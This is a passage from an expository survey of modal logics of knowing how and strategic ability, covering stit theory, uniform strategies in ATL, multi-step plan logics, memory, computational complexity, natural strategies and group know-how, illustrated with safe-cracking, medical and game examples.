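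For models that meet Horty and Pacuit's conditions, and for any φ that contains no reference to knowledge, Duijf and colleagues prove that [i kstit]φ is true at a point of the old model exactly when Kᵢ[i]φ is true at the same point of the new one. The old formula is true when φ holds at every point that is compatible with what i knows about the moment and where she performs the same type of action. The new relation links the present point to exactly those points, so the truth of both formulas depends on φ holding at the same points. Epistemic ability can therefore be expressed as ◇Kᵢ[i]φ after all. In the coin puzzle, this formula is now true for the agent who sees the coin and false for the one who doesn't.

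The change also separates what an agent knows before choosing from what she knows while acting, which economists call *ex ante* and *ex interim* knowledge. In an example from Herzig and Troquard, Mary can see that the lamp is on and knows that the switch works, but she doesn't know whether the lamp will be on in a moment until she decides whether to toggle it. In 2006 they had already built a model that links choices of the same type across indistinguishable moments. In their logic, an agent who knows how to bring something about also knows that she knows how, but she may have the objective ability without realising it. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca had also replied to Horty and Pacuit, in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (2018), before the general proof appeared.

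The proof shows that two familiar operators can replace the new one, but Duijf and colleagues use the labels to construct the new relation before dropping them. Anyone who builds such a model from scratch still has to decide whether, to an agent who can't see the coin, betting heads when it shows heads is the same action as betting heads when it shows tails. Duijf and colleagues argue that labels don't help with this decision, because they give only "the illusion of informativeness" unless somebody explains why two actions deserve the same label.

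*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) compares the two traditions and finds that they share the same idea of knowing how. In both, an agent knows how to bring about φ if one uniform strategy leads to φ from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. However, *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) still describes the logical form of epistemic ability as an open question, with Horty and Pacuit on one side and Broersen on the other. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) reports the criticism that combining "knows that" with "is able to" does not yield a natural notion of knowing how, and it builds on a framework in which knowing how is a basic operator. The robber example shows why this criticism is right about K⟨⟨r⟩⟩, but the criticism is less convincing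 against ◇K[i], which gives the right answer in the coin puzzle.

### When two actions are the same

Every version of the test depends on the agent doing "the same thing" in different states, so it matters who decides what counts as the same thing. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard examine this in *A Normal Simulation of Coalition Logic and an Epistemic Extension*, using a blind woman, Ann, and two kinds of light control. One is a button that starts a timer. Pushing it gives light whether or not the light was already on, and Ann has no way to switch the light off. The other is a toggle switch, which turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. With either control, Ann can also do nothing. Suppose the light is off and Ann operates the control, and the light comes on.

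| Statement about Ann | Formula | Timer button | Toggle switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of her choices ensures light | ◇[Ann]light | True | True |
| She knows that one of her choices ensures light | K◇[Ann]light | True | True |
| She has a choice by which she would knowingly ensure light | ◇K[Ann]light | True | False |
| She is knowingly ensuring light now | K[Ann]light | True | False |

With the toggle switch, Ann does see to it that there is light, but she doesn't know that she does. As far as she can tell, she may be turning the light off.

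Broersen and colleagues then consider renaming the actions, so that toggling is called "putting the light on" when the light is off and "putting the light off" when it is on. This should not change what Ann knows or can do. In the logics based on ATEL, though, an agent must have the same action names available in any two states it cannot distinguish. Ann now has different names available in the dark room and the lit one, so the two rooms must be distinguishable to her in the model. She would gain knowledge merely because the actions were renamed. Broersen and colleagues avoid this by applying indistinguishability to pairs of a state and an action. Ann then cannot distinguish putting the light on in the dark room from putting it off in the lit one, whatever the actions are called.

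Renaming actions can also cause the opposite and more serious error of crediting the robber with an ability he lacks. Suppose his two actions are "type the right code" and "type the wrong code". Both are available in q1 and q2, so the standard assumption holds. The strategy "always type the right code" then prescribes the same named action in both states, so it counts as uniform. It opens the safe from either state, so the robber counts as having the subjective ability to open it, even from q0. This careless choice of names brings back the mistake in ATEL that uniform strategies were meant to remove. McCarthy and Hayes recognized the same danger in 1969 when they distinguished dialing the combination from dialing one's idea of it.

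So the names have to describe what the agent does from its own point of view, not the result. Herzig and Troquard suggest that two actions are of the same type if the bodily movement is the same, so that turning a lamp on, turning it off and toggling its switch are all one type. This is right for keypads and switches, but its implications are less clear for an agent that acts by signing a form or giving an order, where the same hand movement can serve almost any purpose. A more general criterion, which fits Duijf and colleagues' approach, is whether the agent could tell the two actions apart while performing them. The robber can tell typing 0 from typing 1, but he cannot tell typing the right code from typing the wrong one until the safe opens or the door closes.

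Duijf and colleagues raise a related difficulty about ordinary action words. Horty and Pacuit's typical example of an action type is "opening a window". Suppose a woman is unsure whether an unlocked window is locked. Opening it is an action available to her, but it would not be available in one of the situations she considers possible. This violates the condition that an agent has the same types of action available in all indistinguishable states. In models that satisfy this condition, ◇Kᵢ[i]φ implies Kᵢ◇[i]φ, so an agent that can knowingly bring something about also knows that it can. Without the condition the implication can fail, much as it did in the ownership logic for the agent who didn't know whether p was its to set. Duijf and colleagues leave open whether ◇Kᵢ[i]φ is still the right formula for epistemic ability in such cases.

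### A test with two sides

These logics suggest that an agent controls whether an outcome occurs only if it has one strategy it can recognise as securing the outcome and another it can recognise as preventing it. In Jamroga and Ågotnes's notation, both 𝕂ₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ and 𝕂ₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩¬φ must be true, where φ describes a whole course of events, such as "the safe is eventually open", and ¬φ its opposite, "the safe never opens".

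The two-sided test is an inference from two definitions by the logicians named above, none of whom states it in this form. Jamroga and Ågotnes require that the agent be able to identify a strategy that works, but only for a single outcome. Van der Hoek and colleagues say an agent controls a variable only if it can make the variable true and can also make it false, but they don't require it to know how. The two-sided test requires the agent to be able to identify a working strategy for each outcome. A clerk who knows the code passes because she can type it or deliberately get it wrong, while the robber fails on both sides.

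The second side is needed because an agent can trivially "secure" what nobody could prevent, which is also why counterfactual influence requires ◇¬φ as well as ◇φ. In stit theory, the *deliberative stit* operator excludes such cases by adding to [i]φ the condition that φ might not have been true. Duijf and colleagues list three versions of this condition for agents with limited knowledge: it is possible that φ fails, the agent knows that this is possible, or the agent at least doesn't rule it out. None requires that the agent could make φ fail on purpose.

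Ann's timer illustrates the difference. She can be certain of light by pushing the button. If she wants darkness, she can only leave the button alone, which works only if the light happens to be off already. She can therefore secure light without controlling whether there is light. Sometimes being able to secure one outcome is enough. A passenger who can reach the emergency brake can stop the train but can't keep it running, and the brake is only meant to stop it. But anyone who claims that a person controls whether the train runs has to show that she can both stop it and keep it running, and that she knows how to do each.

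## Plans of several steps: memory, experiment and reasoning

In the safe game, the robber makes only one move. An agent that acts several times can find things out along the way, so it may know how to reach a goal before it knows every move it will make. In 2015 Yanjing Wang, a logician at Peking University, proposed a logic for plans of several steps in which knowing how is a basic operator. The logic covers only knowing how to achieve a goal. The survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) sets aside several other everyday senses of the phrase, such as knowing how a computer works or how to behave at the dinner table.

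### One fixed sequence of actions

Wang's formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that whenever ψ holds, the agent knows how to achieve φ. The model consists of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action, and the same action may have more than one possible result. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions fixed in advance. Doing nothing counts as the empty plan. Kh(ψ, φ) is true if a single plan meets two conditions:

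1. The plan is *strongly executable* from every ψ-state, meaning that wherever its first steps lead, the next step is available.
2. From every ψ-state, the plan always ends in a φ-state.

Here ψ stands for all the information the agent has, and one plan has to work in every state that fits ψ. Kh therefore requires *de re* knowledge from the start. For example, the plan "type 0" opens the safe if ψ is "the code is 0", but if ψ is only "the banker has set a code", no single plan opens it in every state that fits ψ.

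Fervari's slides *Logic in AI* (2022) give an example with four states. The agent starts in the only state where p is true. Action a takes it to one of two states where r is true, but the agent can't choose which. Action b is available in only one of these two states, and leads from there to a state where q is true. Kh(p, r) is true, because the plan a always ends in an r-state. Kh(p, q) is false, because neither the empty plan nor a leads to q, and the plan ab gets stuck after its first step if a leads to the state where b is not available.

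Now suppose we add an action c that leads to q only from the state where the agent was stuck. Kh(p, q) is still false, because ab gets stuck in one r-state and ac in the other. An agent that can see which r-state it has reached could get to q by doing a and then choosing b or c accordingly, but a fixed sequence of actions cannot express this plan.

### Plans that branch

*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets the plan depend on what the agent observes. In its example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Without the allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With the allergy, surgery is certain to work, but pills may have no effect. The doctor can test for the allergy.

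The doctor can test for the allergy first, then operate if the result is positive and give pills if it is negative. The treatment has to depend on the result, because "test, then give pills" may fail if the patient is allergic, and "test, then operate" is impossible if the patient is not. Fervari and colleagues count having this conditional plan as knowing how to cure the pain. Without a test, the doctor would know only that some treatment works, which is *de dicto* knowledge.

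In this logic, Kh takes only one argument, φ, because the states the agent considers possible take over the role of ψ. A strategy assigns actions to sets of states that look the same to the agent. Each action must be available in every state of its set, and the plan stops at any set without an action. The agent knows how to achieve φ if it has a strategy that always stops after finitely many steps, and only at sets where φ is true in every state. The agent therefore knows that φ is true when the plan stops.

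It follows that an agent that knows how to achieve φ knows that it knows how, and that an agent that doesn't know how knows that it doesn't. The second claim is hard to believe of people, who often discover only halfway through a job that they don't know how to finish it.

### Plans an agent cannot tell apart

Fervari objects that in Wang's original logic, ability and knowledge coincide. The arrows in the model describe what actions do, but nothing describes how the agent sees those actions. If a fixed plan leads from every ψ-state to φ, the agent automatically knows how to get there.

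*Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* fixes this by giving each agent a set of plans that it is aware of, divided into groups of plans it cannot tell apart. The agent knows how to get from ψ to φ only if there is a group in which every plan meets Wang's two conditions. In the four-state example, an agent that cannot tell a from ab no longer knows how to reach r, because ab can get stuck. An agent that has the same actions available but can tell the two plans apart still knows how to reach r.

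The paper's main example is a fire in a building with stairs, a ramp and a lift. The stairs and the ramp lead to safety, but the lift may not. Somebody with emergency training regards the stairs and the ramp as equally good and the lift as different. She knows how to get out, even though she treats two of the routes as the same. Somebody who thinks all three are equally good does not know how to get out, even if he happens to take the stairs.

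For the unlabelled switch, not knowing what an action does was the same as not knowing a fact about the wiring. One could treat the lift the same way by adding a state in which it is safe during a fire. Grouping the plans is simpler when the agent has never considered the difference or doesn't know that a plan exists. But the logic has no operator for knowing facts, so it cannot express that one person knows that another knows the way out.

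The repair also changes which laws hold. The table compares the three logics.

| Law | One fixed plan | Branching plans | Plans the agent may confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| If φ is already guaranteed, the agent knows how to achieve it | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Someone who knows how to reach a point from which she knows how to achieve φ knows how to achieve φ | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Knowing how to achieve φ includes knowing how to achieve whatever φ guarantees | Holds | Holds | Holds |
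| Knowing how to achieve φ and knowing how to achieve χ means knowing how to achieve both together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last law fails because the two goals may need different plans. As Fervari and colleagues put it, someone can know how to get drunk and how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk. The first law depends on the empty plan. In the third logic, an agent may lack that plan or confuse it with another.

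The second law is about joining two steps. It is obvious for fixed plans, since one can carry out the first plan and then the second. It is harder to prove for branching plans, because two of the later strategies may pass through the same situation and prescribe different actions there. Fervari and colleagues rank the later strategies, use the higher-ranked one wherever two conflict, and prove that the combined strategy still always reaches the goal.

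In the third logic, an agent can know how to do each of two steps without knowing how to do them in sequence. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* illustrates confused plans with a baker who doesn't realise that the order of milk and flour matters. She knows how to put milk in an empty bowl and, given a bowl of milk, how to add flour and get a good dough. But she treats "milk, then flour" and "flour, then milk" as the same plan, so if only the first gives a good dough, she doesn't know how to make one from an empty bowl. The paper defends this result by arguing that an agent may know both steps without having worked out how to put them together. That is plausible for someone planning ahead, but less so for someone who has already added the milk and needs only the second step. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends the question to steps known by different people.

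### What memory adds

A plan with several steps is of little use to an agent that forgets the earlier steps. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, show this with a system that runs in two stages. In the second stage, the system is in one of two states that the agent cannot tell apart. Instruction 0 leads to the goal from one state, and instruction 1 leads to it from the other. An agent that starts in the second stage, like the robber, knows that one of the instructions works but not which one.

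If the agent instead starts in the first stage, it again can't tell which of two states it is in, but instruction 1 leads from both to the same second-stage state, the one where instruction 0 works. If the agent gives instruction 1 and remembers doing so, it knows that it has reached this state, even though the other second-stage state looks the same. It therefore knows how to reach the goal. So at the start, the agent knows how to reach a state in which it will know how to reach the goal.

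A reset button in the vault would do the same for the robber. Suppose pressing it sets the code to 0 and changes nothing visible. He can then open the safe by typing 0, provided he remembers pressing the button. If he forgets at once, the vault looks the same to him before and after the press. A uniform strategy without memory must then prescribe the same action both times, so he either presses the button forever or types a code without knowing whether it is right.

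Naumov and Tao assume *perfect recall*, meaning that an agent remembers everything it has observed and done. Formally, two histories are indistinguishable to the agent if they have the same length, look the same to it at every stage and contain the same actions of its own. A single axiom expresses this assumption. In the case of one agent, if the agent knows how to achieve φ, then it knows how to reach a state in which it knows that φ is true. This holds because the agent remembers what it did and knew beforehand that it would work.

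The logic of branching plans has the same law, but there it holds because the definition of success already requires the agent to know that it has succeeded. Fervari and colleagues admit that this requirement doesn't suit forgetful agents. A sober person may know how to get drunk without knowing how to reach a state in which he knows he is drunk. Their definition also gives the wrong answer in Naumov and Tao's example, because it tests the final result against every state that looks like the present one, including those that the agent's first step has ruled out.

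Memory matters less when nothing is hidden. Maubert and Pinchinat (2012), in *Stratégies uniformes*, point out that in parity games, a class of infinite games used in checking software, players who see everything can win without remembering anything. The present state then contains all the information the past could supply. With hidden information, an observation from ten steps ago may be the only evidence about the current state.

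### Learning by trying

Memory also lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose there are N possible codes, a wrong entry does nothing, and the robber can type as often as he likes. If he remembers which codes he has tried, he can try them all in order without repeating any, and is certain to open the safe within N tries. If all codes are equally likely, he needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average. A five-digit code may take up to 100,000 tries, which at five seconds each is almost six days.

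He needs very little memory for this, since he only has to know which code he typed last, and he could write that down. Without any memory or record of his earlier tries, he could type codes at random. After N random tries, his chance of having opened the safe is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 63 per cent when N is large. No number of random tries makes it certain that he will open it.

If the first error is final, as in the original game, the chance of success is 1/N. If a lock allows k tries, the chance is k/N, up to k = N. A thief who knows nothing about a bank card's four-digit PIN and has three tries has three chances in 10,000 of guessing it. A hundred tries would raise this to one in a hundred, but he would know how to get the money only if he had 10,000 tries.

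The robber's plan for learning the code, "type 0, and if the safe stays shut, type 1", is not strongly executable. If the code is 1, typing 0 sends him to jail, where there is no keypad, so he can't take the second step. The plan ab in Fervari's example had the same fault. Because there are only two possible codes, the robber can infer the right one after a wrong entry, but by then he can't use it.

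When errors are harmless, knowing that one of the available actions works can be enough for know-how, provided the agent has a complete and finite list of candidates, can see the results and remembers earlier tries, and the situation stays the same between tries. The visitor with the unlabelled switch can meet these conditions if she may walk to the other room. She puts the switch up, goes to look at the lamp and, if it is off, comes back and puts the switch down. Blind Ann can't do this with her toggle switch unless somebody tells her whether the light is on. If the banker changed the code after every wrong entry, the robber's record of failed codes would be useless.

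When errors are irreversible, the agent cannot use this route and has to get the information without risking the outcome. The doctor's allergy test, for example, reveals which treatment is right without being a treatment. Some errors are survivable but still too harmful to use as experiments. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* describes a variant of Wang's operator that can exclude them. The formula Kh(ψ, χ, φ) requires a plan that leads from ψ to φ and passes only through states where χ is true. If χ is "the patient is unharmed", a plan that tries the wrong drug first and the right one afterwards does not count.

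Time limits matter for a similar reason. A robber whose errors are harmless knows how to get the safe open eventually, and if he may also walk away, he knows how to leave it shut. He then passes the two-sided test for whether the safe is ever opened, but not for whether it opens on the next try. Fervari and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own law for joining steps. Someone who knows how to enrol in an excellent swimming course knows how to become able to swim, but she doesn't know how to swim now, so the course doesn't help if she has just fallen into a lake.

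### Seeing the whole board

The robber lacks a fact that he could not work out by thinking. A chess player has all the facts, because she sees the whole board and knows the rules, but she may not be able to work out a winning strategy. She considers only one state possible, so in all the logics of strategies and knowledge above, she knows that a strategy works whenever it works from that state. If White can force a win from the opening position, then in these logics everyone who has learned the rules "knows how" to win with White, even a beginner.

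Chess is finite, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. A person can know the rules without knowing whether White has a forced win, but the logics imply that every player knows which of the three is true. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses this example to show what such accounts of knowledge get wrong. They imply that agents already know every consequence of what they know, so agents could never learn anything by thinking. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of *logical omniscience*.

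Full access to a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, is a similar case. Someone who has them can run the network on any input and see every step of the calculation. If some input produces a dangerous output, these logics imply that she knows which one. But an input of 300 binary digits can take 2³⁰⁰ values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no known method finds the dangerous input quickly in every network. Her uninformed influence over what the network does may therefore persist despite full access.

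A theory could avoid omniscience by describing an agent's knowledge as an explicit list of sentences. Singh considers this more accurate for real agents, but notes that it rules out all general inferences, including easy ones that any agent would make. Aaronson dismisses the list too, because it doesn't explain how or why anybody knows what is on it.

He suggests starting from know-how instead. Much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a certain kind of question in a reasonable time. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers contain the same information, but finding the second takes a different method.

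Aaronson shows that this approach need not bring omniscience back, even if anyone who knows how to carry out two calculations also knows how to combine them. In 1965 Alan Cobham proposed rules for building efficient calculations out of simpler ones, including a rule for feeding the result of one into another. These rules produce exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The chess problem therefore comes from counting every strategy that exists as one the agent has found, not from the law for joining steps.

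*Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) applies a similar limit to ability, counting only strategies that an agent can compute within given bounds. Different bounds produce different abilities. But whether an agent has such a strategy is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

### What it costs to find a strategy

How hard it is to find out whether a strategy exists depends on what the agents see and remember. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga give the main results for ATL in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*. These results all assume that whoever checks for a strategy has a complete model of the game.

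| What the agents see and remember | Cost of checking what they can enforce | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| They see everything | Linear | The work grows in proportion to the length of the formula and the number of transitions in the model |
| They see only part and have no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete for a single claim of ability | Checking a proposed strategy is quick, but nobody knows a way of finding one that is quick in every case |
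| They form a group, see only part and have perfect recall | Undecidable | No program can answer correctly in every case |

With full information, a program can work backwards from the goal. It marks the states where the goal is already true, then marks those from which the agents can force the game into a marked state in one move, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. This is tractable in the sense that the running time is linear in the size of the model. But a model of chess that lists every position is far too large to write down, so the method doesn't help a chess player.

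With hidden information, working backwards fails because an agent must make the same choice in places that look the same to it. In the safe game, the program would mark q1 because typing 0 works there, and q2 because typing 1 works there, although no uniform strategy does both. Pilecki and colleagues give an example in which two robots push a carriage between three positions. If robot 1 sees where the carriage is, it can keep the carriage away from one position forever. If two of the positions look the same to robot 1, it can't, because it would have to push in one and wait in the other.

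The program therefore has to consider whole strategies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can tell apart. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Checking a single claim of ability is in NP because the program can guess one strategy and check it. A formula may combine several such claims or deny one, which puts the general problem in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could repeatedly get instant answers to NP questions. Pilecki and colleagues reduce the search in practice by choosing actions only for states that the strategy can reach.

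Perfect recall gives agents more strategies but makes the question harder to answer. What a single agent remembers can be summed up as the set of states it still considers possible, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. In a group, each member must also consider what the others have seen, what they think that member has seen, and so on, with no general limit. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) note in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* that the problem is already undecidable with three agents.

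Undecidability rules out a general method for telling which teams can find a strategy for which tasks. A particular team may still easily find a strategy for a particular task.

### Strategies short enough for a person

One response to these difficulties is to count only simple strategies. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) argue that people are bad at handling complicated plans and unlikely to come up with them. They define a *natural strategy* as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent goes down the list and follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last rule's condition is always true, so the agent always has an action to take. In strategies with memory, the conditions can describe patterns in the past as well as the present state.

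The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩^≤k φ means that agent a has a natural strategy of size at most k that enforces φ. Jamroga and colleagues use a ticket machine to show why size matters. In ordinary ATL, a customer counts as able to get a ticket even if the simplest strategy for this has millions of clauses, but a designer would want to know whether ten symbols are enough. The designer of a voting system would want any strategy for selling one's vote to be complex. If every such strategy takes more than 50 symbols, most voters could neither follow it nor trust the buyer to follow it.

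Their paper on imperfect information makes the conditions depend on what the agent knows. Two robots serve two belts, and any item that arrives at an unattended belt falls and is damaged. Both robots start at the first belt. Robot 1 sees only which belt it is at, and robot 2 sees only whether they are at the same belt. The following strategy prevents all damage:

- Robot 1 always stays where it is.
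- Robot 2 stays if it knows that they are not both at the first belt, and otherwise moves.

Robot 2's first condition is K₂¬init, where "init" means that both robots are at the first belt. This condition has three symbols. Each robot also has one condition that is always true, written as a single symbol, so the total size is five. No strategy of size four works. Every other condition is about what the robot knows, so it has the same truth value in states that the robot can't tell apart, and the strategy is automatically uniform.

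Limiting the size of strategies also reduces the computation needed to check them. For strategies without memory, checking takes polynomial time if the size limit k is fixed and is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if k may vary. With memory, checking needs only polynomial space, even for groups with hidden information. That case is undecidable without the limit, but becomes decidable because there are only finitely many strategies of a given size. Even when checking takes polynomial time, the number of possible strategies can still be very large. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) give a bound on the number of memoryless strategies that grows as (P + B)^(k²) × Aᵏ, with P basic facts, B logical connectives and A actions. With five facts, three connectives, four actions and k = 5, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁵.

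Natural strategies are clearly a better model of what a person can use than arbitrary functions, but size is an imperfect measure. Jamroga and colleagues say that it describes how sophisticated a strategy is, not how hard it is to find. When the code is 0, the robber's strategy "always type 0" has size one, the smallest possible. Their definition uses objective ability, so he counts as able to open the safe even if he doesn't know the code. They add that a simple change would give a subjective version. Any claim that a person knows what to do needs that version.

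The size of a rule also depends on its vocabulary. If a model of a chess game includes "moving the queen keeps a forced win" as a basic fact, a rule can use that fact as a single symbol, even though the players may be unable to tell whether it is true. A bound on size is therefore informative only if the person can readily check the rule's conditions. Action names like "type the right code" caused the same difficulty.

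Sometimes the measure is too strict. Anyone can follow the instruction "Try all the codes in order", but a natural strategy needs a separate rule for each action it uses, so for a five-digit safe its size is at least 100,000. People use loops and counting, which these lists of rules cannot express briefly. The search is impractical because it may take six days. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds limits of this kind, with each action using up part of a fixed budget, such as a drone's battery. It also allows facts to be true to a degree between 0 and 1, as in "keep a safe distance". With a budget of ten entries, the robber's search would no longer count as a strategy for opening the safe.

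Finding a short strategy still takes the most computation, and Aruta, Malvone and colleagues use a language model for this step. The model reads a description of the game and proposes a strategy, which a conventional program accepts only if it works. The researchers built a set of 4,211 problems, including some with no solution within the size limit, and the combined system reached 92 per cent accuracy. It handled games with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents. An accepted strategy is certain to work in the model of the game, regardless of how the language model arrived at it. A failed search is weaker evidence that no strategy exists, because the language model may have missed one.

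## When one party can act and another has the knowledge

The banker knows which key opens the safe, but while he is at lunch, only the robber can press it. Together they have the knowledge and the ability needed to open it. Many people work under a similar division. For example, a pilot acts on what air traffic controllers see, and a minister signs what specialists have drafted. Whether such a group controls an outcome depends on what its members know about the facts and about each other.

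### What a group has to know

Jamroga and Ågotnes also consider a gang of robbers, where it is no longer obvious whose knowledge of the plan counts. Logicians distinguish three kinds of group knowledge.

| Kind | Meaning | Where the statement has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | The members would know it if they pooled all their information | In every state that no member can rule out |
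| Mutual knowledge | Every member knows it | In every state that at least one member cannot rule out |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on | In every state that a chain of such uncertainties can reach |

Suppose two robbers stand at keypads in separate rooms, and the safe opens only if both type the right digit at the same moment. Each has found out the digit that the other has to type. They have distributed knowledge of the code, and a short phone call would let them open the safe, but without it each can only guess. If each had found out his own digit instead, they would have the same information in total, and both could type the right digit without talking.

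In the logics that descend from ATL, a group's uniform strategy is a list of uniform strategies, one for each member. *Representing Strategies* (2016) points out that each member therefore has to know only his own part. This requirement is stronger than distributed knowledge of the joint strategy, because each member has to know the part he carries out, but weaker than mutual knowledge, because no member has to know the whole strategy.

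A robber who knows only his own digit doesn't know that the safe will open, since his partner may be guessing. If a wrong digit sends them both to jail, he has good reason not to enter his digit.

Even two robbers who know every way to open the safe may not know which digit to type. Suppose it opens if both type 0 or both type 1. They agree beforehand to use the lowest digit that works, but at that point they know only about 1. Each later finds out privately that 0 works too. Robber 1 doesn't know that robber 2 has found this out, so he thinks robber 2 might type 1. If he learns that robber 2 knows, he still has to wonder whether robber 2 expects *him* to type 1. Each further level of knowledge removes one doubt but leaves another, and only common knowledge that 0 works removes them all. So a group that wants to be sure of success without talking seems to need common knowledge of one particular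 strategy, although it may succeed with less.

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, note that when the members of a political faction meet and share all their information, their distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge. They contrast this with the Two Generals' Problem, in which two generals must attack at the same time but any messenger between them may be captured. Whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, so no number of confirmations makes the time of the attack common knowledge.

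The people who find the plan need not be the ones who carry it out. In another example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, a company can produce on its own, produce as a subcontractor of a larger firm, or wait. The market cycles from a bad phase to one that favours small and medium firms, then to an oligopoly, and back. Producing alone succeeds only in the second phase and subcontracting only in the oligopoly, but the managers cannot tell the three phases apart. They can hire two consultants, one who recognises only the oligopoly and one who recognises only the bad phase.

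In the phase for small firms, neither consultant can name the right plan alone, because each still considers two phases possible. If they pool their information, they can rule out the other two phases and tell the company to produce on its own. In the bad phase, even their pooled information doesn't give the company a plan it can follow unaided, because it would have to wait now and produce later, and it can't tell the two situations apart. The consultants can only tell it to wait and ask them again.

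### Logics of group know-how

Naumov and Tao's logic describes what a group C can do in one step. It has three operators:

- K_C φ means that C has distributed knowledge of φ.
- S_C φ means that C has a joint action that leads to φ, whatever everyone else does.
- H_C φ means that C knows how to achieve φ: the same joint action leads to φ from every state that C considers possible after pooling its information.

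A group can be in the robber's position too, with K_C S_C φ true and H_C φ false. In Naumov and Tao's example, three agents a, b and c each vote left or right, and the majority decides where the system goes next. A left majority reaches the goal from state 1, and a right majority reaches it from states 2 and 3. The system is in state 2, which a cannot tell from state 1 and c cannot tell from state 3. Agent b cannot tell any of the three states apart.

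| Pair | States the pair considers possible | Vote that reaches the goal | Does the pair know how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 and 2 | Left in state 1, right in state 2 | No |
| b and c | 2 and 3 | Right in both | Yes |
| a and c | Only 2 | Right | Yes |

Any two votes are a majority, so the three pairs have the same power and differ only in what they know. Naumov and Tao discuss the first two pairs, and the third row follows from their definitions. b and c know how to reach the goal without knowing which state they are in.

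*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) has a wartime example. After an intelligence report on the Germans, the British know that some strategy would save a convoy, but not which one. The Russians presumably know where their own mines are, so in this case an ally has the knowledge the British lack.

Naumov and Tao prove that a short list of axioms yields every law of their logic. The main laws are:

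- *Strategic truth*, H_C φ → S_C φ: a group that knows how to do something is able to do it.
- *Introspection*, H_C φ → K_C H_C φ and ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ: a group knows whether it knows how.
- *Monotonicity*, H_C φ → H_D φ if D contains C: new members never destroy know-how.
- *Cooperation*, H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ) if C and D have no members in common. If one group knows how to ensure that φ brings ψ with it, and another knows how to achieve φ, together they know how to achieve ψ.
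- *Epistemic determinicity*, of which a simple case is K_C S_∅ φ → H_C φ: a group that knows φ will happen whatever anyone does "knows how" to achieve it.

Under the last law, anyone who knows that the sun will rise knows how to make it rise, even though she would fail the two-sided test of control. Monotonicity is plausible only because the logic assumes that members share everything they know without effort, which is true of few committees.

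Liu and Wang extend group know-how to plans of several steps, and their account allows a group to do more than its members could do separately. Two people can carry a heavy couch around a corner, although neither person's part would accomplish anything alone. Members can also act at the same time or one after another, as when one mathematician can prove a lemma and another can prove the theorem from it.

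Their main worked example is of this last kind. A patient has two illnesses. Doctor 1 is sure only of the first, and Doctor 2 is sure only of the second. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other one. Neither doctor knows how to cure even the illness she is sure of, because the right treatment differs between two situations she can't tell apart. Together they know that the patient has both illnesses and therefore which treatment each illness needs, so they know how to cure both by treating them at the same time.

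In this logic too, larger groups keep the know-how of smaller ones, and the law for joining steps holds for groups as it does for single agents. But the cooperation law fails, because two groups that each know how to reach a goal may not know how to reach both goals together. One group may need fewer steps, and its result may not last until the other group finishes. Their actions may also conflict, for instance if one has to open a door that the other has to close.

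Both logics describe groups whose members can talk to each other. In Liu and Wang's, the next action depends on everything the members jointly know at that point, so they must keep pooling their information until the plan is finished. Naumov and Tao say that distributed knowledge suits a panel of experts, and they leave common knowledge for later work. For a group whose members cannot talk, H_C describes what they could do if they were able to talk first.

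### Knowing another agent's strategy

Agents who cannot talk can still learn by watching each other, provided they know the rules the others follow. Most logics assume either that agents know nothing about each other's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows for cases in between. Its models include a list of who knows whose strategy, in which "ba" means that b knows a's strategy and "aba" means that a knows that b knows it.

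They apply this to Hanabi, a card game in which the players work together to lay down cards in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints. Suppose it is a's turn, followed by b's and c's. Player b has a 1, and c has a 2. If a tells b about the 1, b will play it. But a can use the hint better by telling c about the 2. Player b infers that she must have the 1 that goes before it and plays it, and c then plays the 2. Players call this move a *finesse*.

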